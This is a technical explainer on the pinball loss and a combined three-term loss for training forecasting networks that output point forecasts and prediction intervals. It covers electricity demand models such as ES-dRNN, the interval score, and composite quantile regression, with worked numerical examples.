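# Training one loss for both point forecasts and prediction intervals: the pinball loss with a weighted quantile penalty

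## Quantiles, prediction intervals and the pinball loss

An electricity grid operator planning tomorrow's generation wants a single figure for demand at each hour, called a point forecast, and a range that will contain the actual demand nine times in ten, called a prediction interval. One common method is to make the point forecast first and then put a range around it based on the size of recent errors. A model can also output the point forecast and the two ends of the interval together, and learn all three from a single loss function. A loss function scores a forecast against the actual outcome, with higher scores for worse forecasts, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average score. Here the loss is a weighted sum of three copies of a short formula called the pinball loss. The meaning of each output depends on which forecast minimizes that formula on average.

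### Quantiles, coverage and sharpness

Tomorrow's demand, Y, is uncertain, so we describe it with a probability distribution, where F(c) is the probability that Y falls below a level c. The quantile of order q is the level where F equals q, so demand falls below it with probability q. The median is the quantile of order 0.5. A 90% prediction interval usually runs from the quantile of order 0.05 to the quantile of order 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of an outcome beyond each end.

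The 90% is the nominal coverage, the share of outcomes that the interval should contain. The achieved coverage is the share that it does contain. A forecaster can get this share right with poor intervals, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ every time. Another ignored it and issued the same interval in every round, based on the long-run spread of outcomes. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% and 90.7%, but the informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the other's were 4.65.

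Narrowness of this kind goes by the name of sharpness. The rule that Gneiting and colleagues proposed is to prefer the sharpest forecasts among those whose stated probabilities agree with the outcomes. They applied it to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington, with these results for the 90% intervals:

| Method | Achieved coverage | Average width (m/s) |
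|---|---|---|
| Latest observed speed, with a range from recent errors | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive model (predicts from the site's own past) | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching model that adds data from nearby weather towers | 88.4% | 5.31 |

The regime-switching model's intervals miss the observed value a little more often than they should. If the model's errors were roughly normal, widening the intervals by about 5% would correct this. They would then be about 5.6 m/s wide, still clearly narrower than the autoregressive model's. The interval score combines width and coverage in one number by adding a penalty for each miss to the interval's width.

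### The pinball loss

For a forecast c, an outcome y and an order q between 0 and 1, the pinball loss is

- q · (y − c) when the outcome is at or above the forecast,
- (1 − q) · (c − y) when the outcome is below it.

*Deep Learning for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Yu, Bunn and colleagues, 2026) writes the pinball loss for quantile level q as the larger of q(y − c) and (q − 1)(y − c), where y is the actual value and c is the forecast. Plotted against the error, the loss is two straight lines that meet at zero. With q = 0.5, the lines are equally steep. With q = 0.9, each gigawatt of demand above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each gigawatt below it adds 0.1.

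A small example shows the effect of weighting errors above and below the forecast differently. Suppose that tomorrow's peak demand, in gigawatts, has eleven equally likely values: 41, 43, 44, 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 54 and 60. For several candidate forecasts, the table lists the total distance to the outcomes above the forecast, the total distance to those below it, and the loss after each total is multiplied by its weight.

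| Forecast | Total distance above | Total distance below | Loss, q = 0.5 | Loss, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 27 | 16 | **21.5** | 25.9 |
| 48 | 22 | 22 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 51 | 12 | 45 | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| 54 | 6 | 72 | 39.0 | **12.6** |
| 60 | 0 | 132 | 66.0 | 13.2 |

At order 0.5 the best forecast is 47, the middle value. At order 0.9 it is 54, with nine outcomes below it and one above, because the loss falls until the forecast reaches 54 and then rises slightly. Between 51 and 54, nine outcomes lie below the forecast and two above, so each extra gigawatt adds 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to the loss and removes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Just beyond 54, ten outcomes lie below and one above, so another gigawatt adds 1.0 and removes 0.9.

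### Why the loss is smallest at the quantile

The same bookkeeping works for any distribution. The expected loss of a forecast c is

L(c) = q · E[max(Y − c, 0)] + (1 − q) · E[max(c − Y, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Raise c by a very small amount. Outcomes above the forecast, which have probability 1 − F(c), each become cheaper at the rate q. Outcomes below it, which have probability F(c), each become dearer at the rate 1 − q. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

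L′(c) = −q · (1 − F(c)) + (1 − q) · F(c) = F(c) − q.

F never decreases as c rises, so the slope is negative while F(c) is less than q and positive once F(c) is greater. The average loss is therefore smallest where F(c) = q, at the quantile of order q. This holds for any distribution for which the average loss is finite.

Roger Koenker gives this derivation in *Quantile Regression* and interprets it in terms of the relative losses from underestimates and overestimates. If an underestimate incurs three times as much loss per unit as an overestimate, the best forecast is the 75th percentile, because an outcome is three times as likely to fall below it as above it. He also covers the one case in which the best forecast isn't unique. When F equals q over an interval, every point in that interval has the same loss. This happens in a sample whenever the number of observations times q is a whole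 number. With ten outcomes in ascending order and q = 0.9, any forecast between the ninth and the tenth is equally good.

The expected loss is quite flat near its minimum, so a very small difference in loss can accompany a visible error in coverage. For a normal distribution, a forecast a tenth of a standard deviation above the 0.9 quantile has an expected loss only about half a percent higher than the best possible, but outcomes fall below that forecast 91.6% of the time instead of 90%.

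So far c has been one number for one distribution, but a forecasting model needs a different quantile for a cold Monday than for a mild Sunday. Bassett and Koenker (1978) introduced quantile regression in *Regression Quantiles*. They replaced the constant c with a linear function of explanatory variables and chose its coefficients to minimise the summed pinball loss. The case q = 0.5 is fitting a line by least absolute error, and Boscovich had tried a version of it in the eighteenth century on measurements of the shape of the earth. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recalls no earlier recognition that regression for the other quantiles might be of interest.

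He also explains what first convinced the two of them that the fitted lines should be called quantiles. If a linear model with an intercept and p coefficients is fitted to n observations, and N of them fall strictly below the fitted surface, then, ties aside, q must lie between N/n and (N + p)/n. With 1,000 observations, ten coefficients and q = 0.9, between 890 and 900 observations fall below the surface. This is guaranteed only for the data used to fit the model, not for new data.

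Neural networks can use the loss in the same way, since gradient-based training needs only its slope with respect to the forecast, which is −q when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − q when it is below. Yu and colleagues found that most deep-learning studies of day-ahead electricity price forecasting before 2022 trained models on absolute or squared error. After 2023, a growing number used losses for probabilistic forecasts, including the pinball loss.

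### The median and the mean

At order 0.5, the pinball loss gives over- and under-prediction the same weight of one half, so it equals half the absolute error. Halving a loss does not move its minimum, so the median minimises both losses in expectation. The mean minimises the expected squared error, because the slope with respect to the forecast c is 2(c − E[Y]), which is zero at c = E[Y].

In the eleven demand values above, the median is 47 and the mean is 48, because the single value of 60 pulls the mean up. If that value were 71, the mean would rise to 49 and the median would stay at 47. The choice of loss can change the target a lot when the distribution is skewed, but has no effect on it when the distribution is symmetric, because the mean and median are then equal.

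*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated a volatile asset whose value each day is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, where σ changes from day to day. Each day's distribution is strongly skewed, with a mean of σ², a median of only 0.455σ², and about 68% of outcomes below the mean. One forecaster knew σ and reported the mean every day. Another reported 0.05 every day, although the asset's long-run average value is 1. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The informed forecaster had the right distribution but reported the wrong feature of it for absolute error. Reporting the median instead reduced the average absolute error to 0.86.

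Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a point forecast must either announce the loss in advance or name the feature wanted, such as the mean or a given quantile, and then score forecasts with a loss that this feature minimises on average. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that it is rarely evident which feature a forecaster should report. The absolute percentage error, the most used measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, divides each error by the outcome. This gives low outcomes extra weight, so the forecast that minimises the measure generally lies below the median. The grid operator's single figure is therefore undefined until someone decides what it is for. The median is right if the figure should be as close as possible to demand in gigawatts, on average, and the mean is right if the penalty for a miss grows with its square.

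### Quantiles under a logarithm

Forecasters often train on the logarithm of demand so that a 5% error counts the same in a small region as in a large one. The logarithm keeps values in order, so if demand falls below some level with probability q, its logarithm falls below the logarithm of that level with the same probability. A model can therefore learn the quantiles of log demand, and exponentiating its outputs gives the quantiles of demand. The same holds for any increasing transformation, and prediction intervals keep their coverage when converted back to the original scale.

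Means do not have this property. Averaging the logarithms of the eleven demand values and exponentiating the result gives 47.7 GW, below the true mean of 48 GW. When the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the quantity's mean is 13% above its median, and exponentiating the mean forecast of the logarithm gives the median. According to the R Documentation page *Box Cox Transformation*, which covers a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm, a plain back-transformation produces median forecasts, and users who want means must turn on an adjustment.

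The choice of scale can still affect a fitted model. According to Gneiting, apart from technical conditions, the only losses minimized at the quantile of order q are the pinball loss applied to some increasing transformation of both forecast and outcome. These losses have the same target but weight misses differently. On the log scale, for example, the loss depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast. A model too simple to match the quantile in every situation will therefore make different compromises on the original and log scales.

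R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) gives a reason to want mean forecasts, which is that an organisation can add them across regions, but cannot do the same with medians. For example, two independent quantities that are each exponentially distributed with mean 1 have medians of 0.69. These add up to 1.39, while the median of the total is 1.68. Adding upper bounds gives a result that is too high instead. The two 0.95 quantiles add up to 5.99, while the 0.95 quantile of the total is 4.74. A grid operator who adds regional upper bounds in such a case gets a national bound that is far too high, and does better to forecast the quantiles of national demand directly.

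## The combined loss and how a network is trained on it

A point forecast with a prediction interval consists of three quantiles, each with its own pinball loss. The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each quantile. Slawek Smyl's 2017 conference slides, *Ensemble of Specialized Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, describe running the same neural network several times, with a different quantile order each time, to form the intervals. The computing time grows with the number of quantiles, and the separate networks can't share what they learn about the series.

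### From separate models to one loss

In 2018 Smyl won the M4 competition, in which contestants forecast 100,000 time series and gave a 95% prediction interval for each forecast. His entry had the most accurate point forecasts and the most precise intervals. It combined exponential smoothing, a statistical technique that tracks the level and seasonal pattern of a series with running averages, and a recurrent neural network, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next.

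The entry still used separate models for point forecasts and prediction intervals. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains that he built both for each of six groups of series, from yearly to hourly. The point models used the pinball loss, usually with an order slightly below 0.5 to counter a tendency to forecast too high. The interval models had an output layer twice as long, to hold a lower and an upper bound, and their loss was based on the competition's measure for intervals. That measure, a scaled interval score, divides the interval score by the average error of a simple benchmark forecast on the past of the series. According to Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, an article on Uber's website, he trained on the numerator alone because his network already worked with values divided by the level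 of the series.

Separate models have the advantage that each can have its own training schedule, whereas a model that outputs both points and intervals must use one schedule for both. In all six groups, Smyl trained the interval model for more epochs (rounds of training) than the point model, for example 29 against 12 for yearly series and 14 against 10 for monthly ones. His entry consisted of four programs, but he wrote that two would probably be enough if the competition were held again, since a change to the loss and the architecture would let one program produce points and intervals together.

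Smyl, Dudek and Pełka made this change for electricity demand in *ES-dRNN* (2021). Their model forecasts the next day's 24 hourly values, with a 90% interval for each, for 35 European countries. They list its three-term loss among the paper's contributions. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2024.

### The formula

For an actual value y, the combined loss is

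ρ_q*(y, m) + γ · [ρ_qL(y, l) + ρ_qU(y, u)],

where

- m is the point forecast, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds of the interval;
- ρ_q(y, c) is the pinball loss of a forecast c at order q;
- q* is the centre order, which is 0.5 unless the forecaster moves it to correct a bias;
- q_L and q_U are the bound orders, for example 0.05 and 0.95 for a 90% interval;
- γ is the interval weight, a number of zero or more. Smyl and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.5 as its typical range.

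With γ = 0, the bounds receive no training. With γ = 1, all three terms have the same weight but not the same size. If outcomes follow a normal distribution and all three outputs are at the right quantiles, the expected loss of the two bounds combined is only about half that of the median, because 95% of outcomes lie on the side of each bound where the loss is 0.05 per unit of distance.

Smyl has used the loss in later models too. *ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2022) keeps the loss but changes the network. *Context Neural Networks* (Sriramulu, Bergmeir and Smyl, 2024) gives the same formula, with γ = 0.4, for a model tested on road traffic, the electricity use of 321 clients and the load at 1,494 points of the European grid. But it compares the model only with point forecasting models and uses a single quantile, of order 0.48, so its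 results can't show how well the loss trains intervals on such data.

### One network with three outputs

ES-dRNN, like the M4 entry, has an exponential smoothing part and a recurrent network. The smoothing part keeps a running estimate of the level of demand and a seasonal factor for each of the 168 hours of the week. A factor of 1.05 means that demand in that hour is usually 5% above the level. When a new value z arrives for an hour with seasonal factor s, the updates are

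- new level = α · z/s + (1 − α) · old level,
- new seasonal factor = β · z/level + (1 − β) · s.

The coefficients α and β lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly the estimates follow the latest data. They are constants in ordinary exponential smoothing, but the ES-dRNN network corrects them every day.

The network moves through the data one day at a time. Its main input is the previous 168 hours of demand, with each value divided by the average of those hours and by its seasonal factor, then log-transformed. It also receives the seasonal factors for the coming day, the average level, the day of the week, the day of the month and the week of the year. Three layers of recurrent cells process these inputs. Each cell combines its memory of the previous day with its memory of an earlier day, two days back in the first layer, seven in the second and four in the third. The seven-day link matches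 the weekly cycle of demand.

A final linear layer produces 74 numbers: 24 hourly point forecasts, 24 lower bounds, 24 upper bounds and the two corrections for α and β. This layer has 60 inputs, so it contains roughly 4,500 of the model's about 229,000 parameters, or 2%. The point forecasts and the bounds have separate weights only in this layer. Almost all the other parameters are shared, so they influence the point forecasts and both bounds.

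The outputs are on the scale of the network's inputs, so the model has to convert them back to demand. It exponentiates each output, then multiplies by the seasonal factor for the hour and by the average demand of the past week. Suppose the average is 20 GW and the seasonal factor is 1.05. Outputs of −0.069 for the point forecast, −0.100 for the lower bound and −0.0096 for the upper bound give a forecast of 19.6 GW with an interval from 19.0 to 20.8 GW.

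The loss compares the forecasts before they are multiplied by 20 GW with the actual demand divided by 20 GW. The forecasts are then m = 0.98, l = 0.95 and u = 1.04, and an actual demand of 20 GW becomes y = 1.00. The division matters because one network learns from all 35 countries. Without it, a 2% error would count a hundred times as much in a country with an average demand of 50 GW, where it is 1 GW, as in one with an average of 0.5 GW, where it is 0.01 GW.

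The division doesn't change which quantile each output estimates, because dividing by a positive number known in advance keeps values in order. The loss compares forecasts with outcomes after exponentiating, so it measures errors as shares of average demand rather than as differences between logarithms.

### A worked example

The table shows the loss for these forecasts with γ = 0.3 and orders 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. In the first case actual demand is 20 GW, inside the interval. In the second it is 21.2 GW, slightly above the upper bound.

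| | Outcome 1.00 | Outcome 1.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast, 0.98 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0100 | 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.0400 |
| Lower bound, 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0055 |
| Upper bound, 1.04 | 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0020 | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0190 |
| Sum of the two bound terms | 0.0045 | 0.0245 |
| Combined loss | 0.0100 + 0.3 × 0.0045 = **0.01135** | 0.0400 + 0.3 × 0.0245 = **0.04735** |

The loss is 0.036 higher in the second case. The point forecast accounts for 0.030 of the increase and the bounds for 0.006.

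### From the loss to an update

The loss from a single hour is a poor basis for updating the parameters, so the training program averages the loss over many hours before each update. It picks a random starting date and a few countries at random, two at first and five from the fourth epoch onwards. It runs through three weeks of data without counting any errors, because the smoothing formulas need at least two weekly cycles to settle. Then it steps through 50 days and averages the hourly losses, which number 2 × 50 × 24 = 2,400 with two countries. Smyl and colleagues also tried stretches of 20 and 30 days, which gave worse results.

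The program then calculates the gradient, the slope of the average loss with respect to each parameter. The optimizer Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, uses the gradient to make one small change to all the parameters. In the worked example, the slopes with respect to the three forecasts are as follows.

| | Outcome 1.00 | Outcome 1.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lower bound | −0.3 × 0.05 = −0.015 | −0.3 × 0.05 = −0.015 |
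| Upper bound | 0.3 × 0.05 = +0.015 | −0.3 × 0.95 = −0.285 |

A negative slope means that a higher forecast would have lowered the loss. The outcome of 1.00 therefore pushes the point forecast up and the interval's bounds slightly inward. The outcome of 1.06 pushes the upper bound up 19 times as strongly as an outcome inside the interval pushes it down, and this ratio moves the bound towards the 0.95 quantile. The slopes don't depend on the size of a miss, so an outcome of 1.50 would have raised the upper bound no more than 1.06 did, and one extreme hour can't dominate an update.

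The slopes pass back from the three outputs through the network. The shared parameters receive the sum of the point forecast's contribution and the bounds' contribution. The interval weight γ scales the bounds' contribution, so it can affect the point forecast. The slopes also reach α and β through the seasonal factors, so training adjusts the smoothing along with the network.

Smyl and colleagues trained for nine epochs, reducing the step size from 0.003 to 0.0001. They report 2,500 updates per epoch in their paper on the version with dynamic attention. At that rate, nine epochs would be 22,500 updates. For the final ES-dRNN forecasts, they trained 100 copies of the model from different random starting values and averaged the outputs, although they found that five copies were often enough. One training run took less than an hour on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

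### The bound terms and the interval score

The two bound terms are equivalent to a much older measure. Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972) worked out the ideas behind the interval score, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it in its usual form. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

- u − l when the outcome is inside the interval,
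- (u − l) + (2/α) · (l − y) when the outcome is below it,
- (u − l) + (2/α) · (y − u) when the outcome is above it.

A central interval leaves the same probability, α/2, beyond each end, so its bound orders are α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome is inside the interval, the lower bound's pinball loss is (α/2)(y − l) and the upper bound's is (α/2)(u − y). In the sum, y cancels and (α/2)(u − l) remains. If the outcome is above the interval, the sum is

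(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u).

When the outcome falls below the interval, the calculation is the same, with l − y in place of y − u. In all three cases, the two bound terms add up to α/2 times the interval score. In the worked example, α is 0.1 and the interval is 0.09 wide. The interval score is 0.09 for the outcome of 1.00 and 0.09 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.49 for the outcome of 1.06. Multiplying these scores by 0.05 gives 0.0045 and 0.0245, as in the table.

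In this form, each unit of interval width adds γ · α/2 to the combined loss in every hour, whether or not the interval contains the outcome. If the outcome falls outside the interval, each unit of distance between them adds γ. In the example, these amounts are 0.015 and 0.3. The weight γ multiplies both amounts, so their ratio depends only on the nominal coverage. A unit of distance adds 10 times as much as a unit of width for an 80% interval, 20 times as much for a 90% interval and 40 times as much for a 95% interval.

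The same identity connects the loss to the M4 entry. Smyl wrote that he could have trained the interval models on pinball losses of orders 0.025 and 0.975, but chose the interval score because the competition used it. At 95% coverage the interval score is exactly 40 times the sum of those two pinball losses, so the same bounds minimize both. The factor of 40 could matter only relative to other terms in the loss, and the M4 models had one, a penalty on abrupt changes in the estimated level. Apart from that penalty, the ES-dRNN loss is the M4 interval loss, rescaled and set for a different coverage, plus the pinball loss of the point forecast.

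The identity holds exactly only when the bound orders are symmetric around 0.5. In the electricity models, Smyl and colleagues moved the bound orders slightly away from 0.05 and 0.95 to bring coverage closer to 90%. The loss for an outcome inside the interval then depends slightly on the outcome's position, as well as on the interval's width.

### The weighted interval score

Forecasters who issue a median and several intervals often judge them all with a single number, the weighted interval score. For K intervals, Bracher and colleagues define it as

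1/(K + ½) · [½ · |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2) · interval score],

where each interval has its own α. The first term in the brackets is the pinball loss of the median. By the identity above, each term of the sum is the pinball loss of one interval's two bounds. With a single interval, K + ½ is 1.5, and the expression in brackets is the combined loss with γ = 1 and q* = 0.5. That loss is therefore 1.5 times the weighted interval score. For the outcome of 1.00 in the example, the two values are 0.0145 and 0.0097.

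The score is widely used. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions, adopted it for a median and 11 intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts of epidemics, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses it with the same weights and number of intervals. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 used a different form of it, ranking entries by their average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, which is half the weighted interval score.

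A forecast can score well without having the right coverage. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead forecasts of flu activity in the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals had similar average widths, but one model's 80% intervals contained every observation and the other's contained 88%. The first model had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, although its coverage was further from 80%. Its intervals were too wide for their stated coverage, but the other model's penalties for misses were larger.

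With γ below 1, the combined loss gives the point forecast more weight relative to the bounds than the weighted interval score does. At γ = 0.3, each bound has 30% of its weight in that score. This doesn't distort the targets, because the true quantiles minimise the expected score for any set of positive weights. Bracher and colleagues accept that other weights may suit other applications.

Their argument for equal weights is also weaker for one interval than for many. With many evenly spaced quantiles, equal weights make the score closely approximate the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the entire forecast distribution with the outcome. Three quantiles are too few for a close approximation. For a correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the expected continuous ranked probability score is 0.56σ, while the expected weighted interval score with a single 90% interval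 is 0.40σ.

The weight γ can change which of two imperfect models has the lower combined loss. Suppose model A has an average pinball loss of 0.0100 for the point forecast and 0.0080 for the two bounds together, and model B has 0.0110 and 0.0060. At γ = 0.3, model A has the lower combined loss, with 0.0124 against 0.0128. At γ = 1, model B does, with 0.0170 against 0.0180. A forecaster who picks the model with the lowest training loss at γ = 0.3 can therefore choose the one with the worse weighted interval score.

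## When the weight on the interval terms changes the forecasts

How the weight γ affects the forecasts depends on how the model produces its three outputs, as well as on the loss. Smyl and colleagues write that lowering γ makes the point forecast's term more important than the two bound terms, but a lower γ doesn't always give a better point forecast and a worse interval. In some models γ has no effect, and in others a higher γ improves the point forecast.

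### The case for no effect

Each term of the combined loss contains only one output. Write A(m), B(l) and C(u) for the expected pinball losses of the point forecast, the lower bound and the upper bound. Suppose that the model can change any output without changing the other two, and that training finds the outputs with the lowest expected loss. Then

min { A(m) + γ · [B(l) + C(u)] } = min A(m) + γ · [min B(l) + min C(u)].

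The best point forecast m minimises A(m), which doesn't depend on γ. The best lower bound l minimises γ · B(l). Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change where the minimum is, so the same l minimises B(l), and likewise for u. Every γ above zero therefore gives the same three forecasts. For example, with the eleven equally likely demand values used earlier, the best outputs for orders 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 are 41, 47 and 60 GW, whether γ is 0.3 or 3.

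The argument also applies to models with explanatory variables, provided that each output has its own coefficients. Fitting three linear quantile regressions together with the combined loss gives the same lines as fitting them one at a time, whether there are 50 observations or 50,000. Having fewer observations makes all three lines less accurate, but γ does not affect their accuracy.

A weight does change the target when several pinball losses apply to the same output. Halkiewicz (2025), in *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality*, shows that a mixture of two pinball losses, with weights 1 − w and w, equals a single pinball loss whose order is the weighted average of the two orders. If the outcome is exponentially distributed with mean 1, an equal mixture of orders 0.25 and 0.75 has its minimum at the median, 0.693, whereas the two quartiles are 0.288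 and 1.386 and their average is 0.837. The combined loss avoids this blending because each order has its own output.

### How the argument fails

Some networks use one output in two terms of the loss. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) proposes a network that outputs a lower quantile and a positive difference, and adds them to get the upper quantile, so the two can never cross. The lower quantile therefore appears in both pinball losses. Sharing an output doesn't by itself make the optimum depend on the weights, because the network can still produce any correctly ordered pair of values, including the true quantiles.

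Quantile lines fitted separately to a finite sample sometimes cross, so a rule against crossing can matter. Bondell, Reich and Wang (2010), in *Noncrossing quantile regression curve estimation*, fitted several quantiles jointly under such a rule. Their estimator is identical to the ordinary one if the ordinary lines don't cross. With this kind of rule, γ can change the fit only if the lines would otherwise cross.

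Shared parameters are a more serious problem for the argument. If the model is too rigid to reach all three quantiles at once, it has to trade accuracy on one against accuracy on another, and γ affects the balance. More data won't remove this effect. If the model is flexible enough to reach all three, the optimum is the same for every γ, but a fit to limited data misses it by some random amount. Part of the bounds' sampling error then passes into the point forecast through the shared parameters, and vice versa. Early stopping can also make the forecasts depend on γ, because the outputs of a network stopped before the minimum depend on how fast each one was learning, and γ can change those speeds.

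### A real trade: a symmetric interval around a skewed outcome

Suppose that a model outputs a point forecast m and a half-width w, and always gives the interval from m − w to m + w, a natural choice if one thinks of an interval as the forecast plus or minus some amount. Suppose also that the outcome is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and that the interval's bounds target the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles.

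Raising m moves all three outputs up together. Each pinball loss has slope F(c) − q, so the loss is flat in m when

F(m) − 0.5 + γ · [(F(m − w) − 0.05) + (F(m + w) − 0.95)] = 0.

Raising w moves the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The loss is flat in w when the effects of these two changes on it cancel, which requires F(m + w) − F(m − w) = 0.90. The interval therefore has exactly 90% coverage at every γ above zero.

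The outcome is never negative. As long as the lower bound is below zero, F(m − w) is 0, so F(m + w) must be 0.90. The square bracket then equals −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.1, and the first equation becomes

F(m) = 0.5 + 0.1γ.

The point forecast shifts from the median to the quantile of order 0.53 at γ = 0.3 and of order 0.6 at γ = 1. The formula holds up to γ of about 1.84, where the lower bound reaches zero. The expected absolute error of a forecast m is m − 1 + 2e^(−m), and the table shows how it rises with γ. The last row is for a model with three free outputs.

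| Model and γ | Point forecast | Interval | Expected absolute error | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m ± w, γ just above 0 | 0.693 | −0.916 to 2.303 | 0.693 | 5.22 |
| m ± w, γ = 0.3 | 0.755 | −0.793 to 2.303 | 0.695 | 5.10 |
| m ± w, γ = 1 | 0.916 | −0.470 to 2.303 | 0.716 | 4.77 |
| m ± w, very large γ | 1.524 | 0.051 to 2.996 | 0.959 | 3.97 |
| Three free outputs, any γ above 0 | 0.693 | 0.051 to 2.996 | 0.693 | 3.97 |

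For the symmetric interval, a higher γ gives a better interval score and a worse point forecast, as is commonly claimed. Coverage is 90% in every row, and the improvement comes from a narrower interval. When the point forecast m is at the median, the interval extends far below zero, where there are no outcomes. Raising m reduces the part of the interval below zero.

Raising γ from near zero to 0.3 improves the interval score by 2.4% and worsens the absolute error by only 0.3%, because the expected error is flat near the median. At γ = 1 the changes are 8.6% and 3.3%. But the last row has the best value in both columns, so a forecaster facing this trade-off should first ask whether the interval needs to be symmetric. If the outcome's distribution is symmetric, requiring a symmetric interval worsens neither measure, because the median is then the interval's midpoint, and γ again has no effect.

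### A gain: three quantiles with one slope

Sharing parameters across quantiles can also help the median forecast. In a linear model whose random error has the same distribution whatever the predictors are, the quantile lines have different intercepts but the same slopes. Fitting the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles therefore also provides information about the slopes of the median line.

Zou and Yuan (2008) turned this into a method, composite quantile regression, in *Composite quantile regression and the oracle Model Selection Theory*. It minimises the sum of the pinball losses of K quantiles, with K separate intercepts and a single set of slopes. They wanted slope estimates that hold up when errors are so heavy-tailed that least squares breaks down, rather than intervals, and they suggested 19 equally weighted quantiles, from 5% to 95%. With many quantiles and large samples, the method is 95.5%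 as efficient as least squares for normal errors, so the variance of its slope estimates is 1/0.955 times as large. For double exponential errors, which have a sharp peak and heavier tails, it is 150% as efficient. Its relative efficiency exceeds 70% for any error distribution with finite variance that meets their regularity conditions.

Simulations with 100 training observations also compared composite quantile regression with least squares when both used only the predictors that mattered. For normal errors, the average model error was 0.085 for composite quantile regression and 0.079 for least squares. For errors from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the averages were 0.060 and 0.082. For Cauchy errors, which have infinite variance, they were 0.134 and 2,788.

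With shared slopes, the combined loss is composite quantile regression with three quantiles and weights 1, γ and γ. Zou and Yuan used equal weights and left others as an open question. Koenker had studied a weighted version in 1984, and Bradic, Fan and Wang (2009), in *Penalized Composite Quasi-Likelihood for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Variable Selection*, give the large-sample variance for any weights. It is a matrix that depends only on the predictors, times the factor

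V = Σ_j Σ_k w_j w_k · [min(q_j, q_k) − q_j q_k] / (Σ_k w_k f_k)²,

where q_k is the order of the k-th quantile, w_k is its weight and f_k is the density of the errors at that quantile. For least squares, the factor is the variance of the errors.

For orders 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the numerator has these parts:

- The median with itself gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.
- Each bound with itself gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which makes 0.095γ² for the two.
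- The median with each bound gives 0.025. There are two bounds, and each pair appears twice in the sum, so this makes 0.1γ.
- The two bounds with each other give 0.0025, which also appears twice and makes 0.005γ².

The density of a standard normal error is 0.399 at the median and 0.103 at each bound. The factor is therefore

V = (0.25 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ²) / (0.399 + 0.206γ)².

The same calculation for other error distributions needs only different densities.

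| Error distribution | γ = 0 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 1 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| Double exponential | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

For normal errors, raising the weight γ on the interval terms improves the point forecast. Compared with γ = 0, the variance of the slopes is 13% lower at γ = 0.3 and 22% lower at γ = 1. For double exponential errors, lowering γ improves the point forecast, because the median alone is the most efficient estimator and the bounds only add noise.

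In large samples, the shared slope is a weighted average of the slopes that the three quantiles would have if fitted separately, with weights proportional to w_k f_k. For normal errors, the median's share is 87% at γ = 0.3 and 66% at γ = 1. A slope fitted at one bound alone has a high variance factor, 4.5, but its errors are only partly correlated with those of the median slope, so giving it a small share reduces the total variance. The shared slope's variance factor is lowest at γ = 1.07 and then rises towards 2.35, its value when the bounds alone determine the slope. Raising γ slightly above zero reduces the variance only if the average density at the two bounds is more than a tenth of the density at the median. This ratio is 26% for normal errors, 12% for the t-distribution and exactly 10% for double exponential errors.

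Bradic and colleagues calculated the best weights for nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and these weights depend on the errors in the same way. For normal errors, the two outermost quantiles get 0.20 each and the median gets only 0.06, while for double exponential errors the median gets all the weight.

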